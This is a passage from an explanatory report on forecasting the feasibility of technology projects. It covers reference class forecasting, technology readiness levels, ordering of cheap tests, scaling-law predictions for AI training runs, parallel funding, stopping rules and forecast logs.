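Taking the median of experts' forecasts can't remove errors that the experts share. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) studied bets that Google employees made on company questions, and found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets. They used records of office moves to check that this was not just because like-minded people sat together. Forecasts from five engineers who share a room therefore provide less information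 than five independent forecasts.

Some methods of combining forecasts give more weight to experts with good track records. In the best known, Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the organiser already knows, and those who give well-calibrated and informative ranges then count for more. But a short record is mostly luck. If one expert is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 60%, the weaker expert will be ahead about one time in five after 20 questions, and about one time in seventeen after 100. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights, which seems right for a panel that has answered only a few scored questions.

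Some evidence suggests that training helps. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a review for the British government, describes a study of 399 political forecasters in which those trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate than those with no training in it. The most useful part of the training was learning to use comparison classes and base rates. Political questions often resolve within months, though, so those forecasters could learn from their results much faster than a chip designer can.

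### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the use of base rates into a fixed procedure:

1. Find past projects similar to the new one, and record each one's original schedule and what happened.
2. Work out how far each project overran, as a percentage of its schedule.
3. Decide how sure you need to be, find the overrun that this share of past projects stayed within, and add it to the new team's estimate.

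Suppose a team expects to finish a new accelerator in 24 months. The planner finds 20 earlier accelerator projects. Three finished on time or early, 14 finished late and three were cancelled. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Overrun | Past projects that finished within it | Date for the new chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 of 20 (15%) | 24 months |
| 25% | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 months |
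| 50% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 36 months |
| 75% | 16 of 20 (80%) | 42 months |
| 110% | 17 of 20 (85%) | 50 months |

A schedule of 42 months gives 80% confidence that the chip will be finished on time. The team can still aim for 24 months, but a customer who would lose money if the chip were late should plan for 42. The correction applies to the team's estimate before the team adds any allowance for delay. Applying it afterwards would count the same risk twice.

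Excluding the three cancelled projects would have made 36 months look safe enough, because 14 of the remaining 17 (82%) finished within a 50% overrun. When the cancelled projects are included, no date gives 90% confidence, since 15% of such projects never finish. The class is also small, at 20 projects, so a 90% confidence interval for the date by which 80% of such projects would finish runs from 36 months to never.

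The choice of reference class can change a forecast substantially. Oxford Global Projects collected the schedules of 1,318 information technology projects from around the world. The median overrun was zero, but to be 80% confident of finishing on time, a planner would have to add 58% to the schedule, extending a 24-month plan to 38 months. Based on only the 36 British projects in the collection, the planner would have to add 140%, extending the plan to 58 months.

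### How the method has performed

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that 50 earlier public projects had cost 38% more than forecast on average, while 39 transport projects approved after the change cost 5% more.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, because if planners raise every budget by the usual overrun, overruns measured against the new budgets will shrink even if the projects cost just as much as before. The two groups also contained different kinds of project. Calibration is a better test. The British budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them, a difference that could easily be chance. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners had used computer simulations instead. Their budgets were supposed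 to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them, a gap too large to blame on chance.

The British forecasts were much more accurate on average than for individual projects, whose final costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Park's data also leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete, and they don't cover dates.

The best evidence on forecasting dates in Oxford Global Projects' review is a comparison of methods on 56 construction projects. Reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than two standard methods, and its cost forecasts were most accurate when the past projects used for comparison came from the same company. But a study of 65 chemical projects concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. Oxford Global Projects is a consultancy with its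 own database of past projects, so it has an interest in the method's success.

Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (2019) calls the planning-fallacy explanation itself a fallacy. A planner can use the method without knowing which explanation is right, as long as the causes of past overruns still apply.

### When there is no obvious class

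Even if a truly new technology has no reference class, which is a common objection, a planner can borrow percentage overruns from other fields, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested. But ordinary projects may be too easy a comparison. Twenty routine chip designs, for example, would probably not include a delay as long as EUV's fourteen years.

The National Research Council describes a method called structured analogies that makes the choice of analogy less arbitrary. An organiser describes the new project to at least five experts, who list as many similar past cases as they can. Only then do they rate how similar each case is and say which outcome it implies for the new project. The organiser turns these ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome implied by the most similar case. Fixing the rule first makes it harder for people to choose an analogy because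 it gives the answer they want.

If several classes seem equally reasonable, the planner should show the result from each. In the accelerator example, the 80% date is 42 months for the invented class and 38 and 58 months for the two real ones. These dates vary widely, but all are more than a year later than the team's own estimate. The planner should therefore still correct the estimate, even though the choice of class makes the size of the correction uncertain.

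### Asking about one step at a time

Another approach is to split a milestone into steps and ask a different specialist about each, so that an optics specialist, for example, doesn't have to guess about software. The organiser adds a step for problems that nobody has listed, asks for the chance that each step will succeed *if all the earlier ones have*, and multiplies the answers.

This can work well when there are records for each part. Liu and Napier studied 11 projects at Sydney's water company, according to a summary by Oxford Global Projects. Planners had used past projects to estimate a range of costs for each component, then combined the ranges by simulation. The projects came in 3.5% under their estimates on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. A comparison group of 30 conventionally planned construction projects came in 5.2% over on average, with a standard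 deviation of 9.6 points. The groups contained different kinds of work, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

A new technology has no such records, and small errors in the same direction build up. Suppose each of five steps has a 70% chance, but every specialist says 80%. Multiplying their estimates gives 33% for the whole chain, nearly double the true 17%. An expert who judged the whole project at once and was ten points too optimistic would say 27%. If some specialists are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, their errors partly cancel. Splitting a forecast into steps also makes mistakes easier to find later, as it did with Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

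Dates need different treatment, because adding up cautious dates gives a total that is too cautious. Suppose a project has four consecutive steps, each taking six months on average with a standard deviation of two months. If durations are normally distributed, a specialist who wants to be 80% sure of finishing a step will allow 7.7 months, and the four estimates add up to almost 31 months. If the delays are independent, the project has a 95% chance of finishing by then, and an 80% chance of finishing within about 27 months. If one unreliable supplier could delay every step together, 31 months is about right for an 80% chance. The organiser therefore needs to ask what could delay several steps at once, and should compare the final estimate with how long similar projects took.

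### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Optimistic forecasts help programme staff win funding, and doubtful ones may help rivals get that money instead. Anonymity lets a junior engineer safely contradict the boss, but it doesn't stop someone from giving an optimistic number to protect the programme. RAND's experiments can't show whether anonymity reduces this bias, because the students who estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa had no stake in the answers.

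An internal prediction market gives employees a reason to correct their colleagues' forecasts. They trade contracts that pay one unit if an event happens, so a price of 0.30 is a 30% forecast, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can profit by selling. Google ran such a market from 2005, with $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Its forecasts were too optimistic at first. On questions with two possible outcomes, Cowgill and colleagues found that the outcome better for Google had an average price of 0.46 but happened only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally.

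In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) traced this optimism to questions about whether projects would finish on schedule. Project members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on good news. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. The bias had essentially disappeared by late 2007, as traders gained experience and unsuccessful ones dropped out. Koch Industries' market, which covered outside events such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias from the start. At Ford, a market's forecasts of weekly sales had a squared error 25% lower than those of the company's experts, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

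A market's forecasts can also prompt managers to act. Traders gave Google very low odds of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and it failed to do so for six quarters in a row. Management then looked into the problem, changed the search and made the hire the next quarter.

Managers often have little use for such forecasts, as Schwarz found when running Google's second prediction market from 2020 (*The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*). Managers who forecast demand for data centres mostly accepted that the market would be more accurate, but accuracy was not their priority. In 2022 Schwarz ran a forecasting contest on language models, with questions about Google's own plans. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT six months later made it clear that executives had needed forecasts about competitors. Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are much easier to organise,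 since managers don't have to share their own data or admit that their own project is failing.

There is less evidence on independent reviewers. Kahneman told Park that reference class forecasting should reduce deliberate underestimates as well as honest ones, provided an independent agency checks the figures. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into transport planning, expected it to do little where politics is the main cause of underestimates. Planners might also lower their estimates because they know somebody will raise them. Britain's average overrun of 5% suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, but Park did not test the reviewers' effect separately.

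The bets of Google's engineers are probably the best evidence for using reviewers, because the engineers understood the work and most of them did not work on the projects they bet on. A funder could look for similar reviewers, ask them separately from programme staff and rivals, and give their forecasts the most weight when the groups disagree.

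## Testing feasibility in stages during a programme

Even the best-placed reviewer can only give an opinion on feasibility, but once a programme has started, its managers can test the doubtful parts on a small scale and use the results to decide whether to pay for the rest.

### Nine levels of evidence

Many engineering organisations grade such results with technology readiness levels. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the scale to NASA in the 1970s, where researchers and mission planners disagreed about when a technology was ready to fly. The US Department of Defense began requiring it for new programmes in 2001. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how to use the scale in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The table shortens the guide's list of the evidence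 needed for hardware.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Published research on the basic principle |
| 2 | A described application, with analysis to support it |
| 3 | Laboratory measurements of the critical parts, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Laboratory tests of a rough working version |
| 5 | Tests of that version with its supporting parts, in simulated working conditions |
| 6 | Tests of a prototype close to the final performance, weight and size, in simulated working conditions |
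| 7 | Tests of a prototype in real working conditions |
| 8 | Tests of the finished system across all the conditions it should meet |
| 9 | Reports from successful use |

For an AI accelerator, one accurate multiplying circuit on a laboratory bench might be level 3, and a full prototype chip running in a customer's data centre would be level 7.

GAO recommends that an independent team grade the technologies. The team picks out the critical ones, which are those the system needs that are new or used in a new way. It then checks the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests and gives each technology a level. A group of technologies gets the level of its least mature member. Experts told GAO that a rating stays current for only one to six months. NASA allows level 9 only for an identical unit in an identical environment, so a component can also lose that rating when it is used elsewhere.

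GAO wants technologies to reach level 7 before a programme starts designing the product around them, or level 6 where a realistic test is impractical, as it is in space.

### Projects that started too early

GAO's guide compares four products:

| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour munition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
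| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

These cases illustrate the argument for waiting but do not prove it. The Comanche helicopter and the car with new cruise control differed in many ways besides how ready their technology was, and GAO notes that changes in scope and funding also added to the Comanche's overrun.

Larger samples also link mature technology at the start of development to smaller cost overruns. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 defence programmes. Those that had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. In the rest, development costs grew by 32% on average and the schedule slipped by 20 months. In 2007 GAO reported cost increases of 32.3% for programmes that began with immature technologies and 2.6% for those that began with mature ones. Only 16% of the systems had fully mature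 technologies at the start. Both sets of figures probably describe the same 62 programmes, in which case the group with mature technologies contained only about ten. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a review of 52 programmes, found that research and development costs grew by 34.9% in programmes that began with immature technologies.

None of this shows that waiting caused the better results. Programmes that need unproven technology are usually more ambitious, and might have overrun even if they had waited. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that technology maturity affected weapon systems' schedules but not their costs. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. Another study, summarised by Olechowski and colleagues, found no significant link between holding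 a formal readiness assessment and programme performance. This is plausible, because an assessment helps only if somebody delays or changes the programme when the rating is low.

Managers often start programmes before the technologies are mature. The Defense Department has a rapid route for programmes that should finish within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Seven of eight programmes now on the route still have immature technologies. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) adds that many of the technologies were below technology readiness level 6 and some were below level 3. (The headline is wrong, because twelve years is the average time that major programmes take to deliver anything, not the average delay.)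 GAO recommended that the department start such programmes with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

### What a readiness level leaves out

A readiness level describes one component at a time, but components also have to work together. Suppose ten components at level 7 meet at 15 interfaces, and each interface has a 98% chance of working first time. The chance that all 15 do is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%. A technology manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues that many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years came from poor management of interfaces. In a later survey by Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (*Technology readiness levels*, 2020), users of the scale ranked problems of system complexity as the most critical.

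Engineers have proposed a matching nine-level scale for integration, and a formula that combines both scales into one figure for the whole system. A team at the tractor maker John Deere tried the formula and gave up because the mathematics "didn't work". Multiplying or averaging levels in any such formula has no clear meaning, because the levels are ranks and the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7.

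A level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach. An engineering manager at BP described new valves for a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Nobody had tested the valves under the sea, so they were at level 3, and the least-mature-member rule put the whole preventer at level 3 too. A test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5 very quickly, whereas a light source for EUV lithography at level 3 might have needed another decade.

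GAO's guide describes two supplements that deal with this. One rates the difficulty of reaching the desired level from 1 to 5. The other covers the work required for the next step, its cost, its duration and its likelihood of failure. The second is close to a feasibility forecast, and it relies on the expert opinion that the levels were supposed to replace. Opinion also affects the levels themselves. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology inevitably rates it higher than everyone else does.

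### Testing the cheap, doubtful step first

Suppose a project needs two independent steps, and both must succeed. Step A costs 10 to test and fails 20% of the time. Step B costs 2 and fails 50% of the time. A team that starts with B always pays 2, and pays the other 10 only if B works:

2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

A team that starts with A pays 10, and then pays 2 in the 80% of cases where A works:

10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6.

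If both steps work, the team pays 12 in either order. The saving comes entirely from the 60% of cases in which something fails.

In general, B should come first when

(B's chance of failing) / (B's cost) > (A's chance of failing) / (A's cost).

Here the two ratios are 0.25 and 0.02. For a longer list of independent steps, the team works from the highest ratio to the lowest.

The costs are usually easy to estimate, but the chances of failure come from experts, who can be badly wrong. In this example, only a very large error would change the order. Starting with B is best as long as its true chance of failing is above 4%, so the order would hold even if an expert who said 50% had overstated it twelvefold. No mistake about A alone could change the order, because even if A were certain to fail, starting with it would cost 10, compared with 7 for starting with B.

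The order is easier to get wrong when the costs are similar. If B cost 8 instead of 2, A should come first whenever B's chance of failing is below 16%. The two possible mistakes then have different consequences:

| B's true chance of failing | Expert's estimate | Cost of the order chosen | Cost of the best order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17.0 | 16.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 16.4 | 13.0 | 3.4 |

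Overlooking a likely failure does more harm here than worrying about an unlikely one. Panels of researchers have done about as well as a coin toss at predicting which of two ideas would work, so a team with no record of good estimates could reasonably start with the cheapest test.

A cheap test helps only if it can reveal the failure. If a chip overheats only in a full server, a bench test will miss the problem. Testing in sequence also takes time. If A takes ten months and B takes two, a team that starts with B must wait twelve months for a success. Running both tests at once takes ten months but always costs 12, which is 5 more than the average cost of starting with B. The case for this ordering is based on arithmetic, not on the results of programmes that adopted it.

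### Predicting a large training run from small ones

AI developers have an unusually good early test. Before paying for a large training run, they can train much smaller models in the same way and measure how the loss falls as computation increases. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It usually follows a curve of the form

loss = floor + *a* / (computation)ᵇ,

where the floor is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The developer fits the floor, *a* and *b* to the small runs and reads off the loss for the large one.

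According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve in part of a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But OpenAI warned that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one task, for example, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

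The floor is the weak point of the method. The table shows two invented curves that pass through the same two measurements, at 1 and 100 units of computation.

| Computation | Loss if the floor is 1.5 | Loss if the floor is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 1.54 |

More small runs narrow the choice, but random variation between runs leaves some doubt about the floor. That doubt matters more the further the developer extrapolates.

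In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small the runs can be. They fitted curves to the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. How well this worked depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned each small model's training settings, such as how fast it learns. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no curve. With 64, the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

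Small models need a lot of tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations brought the smallest model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million parameters. Four random tries therefore had a 28% chance of including a good combination for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A developer who tunes the small models too little may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work at that size.

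The successful prediction covered roughly an eightfold increase in model size, or about a sixtyfold increase in computation. Beyond that range, Lourie and colleagues found that independent sets of runs gave very different floors. They also compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, which differ in where they place a component that stabilises training. The version now in common use did better at every size near the data. But when each version's curve was fitted with its own floor, the other version seemed to do better eventually, at sizes nobody had tested. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone. They already knew which version was in common use, so this was easier than judging a new design.

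### From loss to abilities

A funder usually wants to know whether a model will write working programs or answer medical questions, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On other tasks, as the loss fell, performance either got worse, improved at first and then declined, jumped, or showed no trend.

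Some of the jumps come from how people score a task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 3% of such problems, one at 90% solves 35%, and one at 98% solves 82%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 report among several works showing that large models' abilities become predictable with better measures. Lourie and colleagues reply that a different measure helps in some cases, but that other jumps remain.

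Small changes in the experiment can also change the trend. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, one study found no trend because its models all had similar losses, while a study with a wider range of losses found one. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

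*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with accuracy on several popular benchmarks following a predictable curve when plotted directly against training computation. The two findings are compatible, since accuracy can be predictable on some benchmarks but unpredictable on most of a broader set. Before relying on such a curve for a particular ability, a developer should check that it predicts the accuracy of a medium-sized model that wasn't used to fit it.

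Lourie and colleagues report in a 2026 paper that when the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer can therefore use small runs to choose between two designs, even without being able to predict what the chosen model will do. This relationship doesn't hold when the data change, so small runs are a less reliable guide to which data to use. The curves also describe only the first stage of training, and much of a model's ability now comes from later stages, such as training it to reason. Even so, predictions from small runs have been better tested against outcomes than other early checks of feasibility, because developers can compare each forecast with the finished model.

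### Funding several routes

When a field has several untested routes to the same result, a funder can pay for more than one, but each extra route adds less to the chance of success than the one before. In the table, every route has a 20% chance of success, as in the earlier example of five routes. In the last column, all the routes need the same new material, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each route has an independent 40% chance of success.

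| Routes funded | Chance of at least one success, independent routes | Chance with a shared material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

If all the routes depend on the same material, adding more can't raise the chance of success above 50%. Suppose success is worth 100 and each route costs 10. If the routes are independent, the fourth raises the chance of success by 10.2 percentage points, so it is worth slightly more than it costs, but the fifth is worth less than it costs. If the routes share the material, the funder should stop at two.

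The funder would do even better by testing the material first. If that test costs 2 and the funder pays for the five routes only after it succeeds, the average total cost falls from 50 to 27, while the chance of success stays at 46%. Asking each team what would make *every* route fail is an easy way to find such assumptions. Teams that trained in the same laboratory or buy from the same supplier may share some without noticing.

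GAO says that agencies often develop similar technologies in parallel early on, before they have the data to choose between them. A NASA manager told Olechowski and colleagues that preparing a fallback is good practice at the agency but not required, and that many projects don't have one. The best argument for pursuing several routes may be that experts can rank them badly, as the chip industry did when it put EUV last of five candidates. But one memorable case can't show how often the extra routes are worth their cost.

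### Deciding in advance when to stop

Suppose finishing a project would cost 30 more and success would be worth 100. Then the project is worth continuing only if its chance of success is above 30%. Money already spent doesn't affect this threshold, because stopping won't recover it.

The team gives the project a 50% chance and plans a test that 90% of workable designs pass, along with 30% of unworkable ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the chance of success to 75%, and a fail lowers it to

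(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

So the team should stop if the design fails. But an enthusiast who started at 90% would still be at 56% after the same failure, and would sincerely argue for continuing. The team can more easily agree on the starting probability and the stopping rule before anyone knows the result. A written rule might be, "If the prototype hasn't run the test program for 24 hours by 1 March, funding ends."

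Many organisations already set required readiness levels at decision points, but they can waive these requirements. At BP, a waiver needs a written report and 15 signatures. The Defense Department leaves the decision to a senior official, who considers the programme's plan for reducing the risk. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal waiver procedure at the other organisations they interviewed, which makes the requirements there less binding.

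Fixed rules also end some projects that would have worked, including 10% of the workable designs in this example. A rule that cancelled EUV for missing its 250-watt target would have been a very expensive mistake. Programmes can limit this damage by specifying in the rule when a project can be reopened, such as when a new material appears or the price of a component falls. The evidence about immature technologies supports having standards, but it doesn't show that programmes with binding stopping rules do better than those whose managers decide case by case.

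### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, drew up a short set of questions for anyone proposing a research programme, and the agency still uses them. In paraphrase, they ask:

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
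- What are the risks?
- What will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final exams?

The last question helps most in judging feasibility, because the proposer must name milestones before receiving funding. An answer might be "By month nine, one test circuit will multiply 8-bit numbers with less than 1% error at half the energy of today's chips". A funder can estimate the probability of meeting that milestone and set a rule for stopping the project if it is missed. The question about current practice can reveal a competing technology, but the proposer also needs to forecast how much that technology will improve.

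Funders rarely test the questions by comparing programmes that answer them with programmes that don't, so the case for them rests on reasoning and long use. DARPA had the questions years before it planned its Autonomous Land Vehicle, but they didn't make its schedules accurate. Still, the vehicle's demonstrations had set dates, which gave the agency a way to judge the project.

### Keeping a log of forecasts

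Most of these methods need estimates of how likely something is to fail, and a programme can check how good its own estimates are by keeping a forecast log. Each entry needs a checkable question, a deadline, a probability, the forecaster's name and a sentence of reasoning. Nobody may edit an entry later, but a forecaster can add a new one. When the deadline passes, somebody outside the team records the outcome and calculates the Brier score.

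Even a few dozen forecasts can be useful. If engineers gave each of 20 milestones an 80% chance and reached only 12, the manager would have good reason to treat their next "80%" as closer to 60%. Well-calibrated engineers would reach 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time if the milestones were independent. With 10 milestones, they would reach 6 or fewer about 12% of the time. Milestones within one project often slip for the same reason, so 20 forecasts from one chip are weaker evidence than 20 from different chips.

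The log should include rejected ideas. If a reviewer gives a route a 5% chance and the programme drops it, the manager can check two years later whether another laboratory made it work. Reviewers can then learn about some of the errors they would otherwise never discover. The log can also record how long each step up the readiness scale took and how often it failed, so that the organisation gradually builds its own reference class.

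The evidence for keeping logs of scored forecasts is indirect. The optimism in Google's internal prediction market faded over time, but scoring may not have been the only cause. A log could do harm if managers used it to set budgets or bonuses, because engineers would then choose easy milestones or put less effort into those they had predicted would fail. It is safer to use the scores to correct forecasts and to decide whose estimates to trust.
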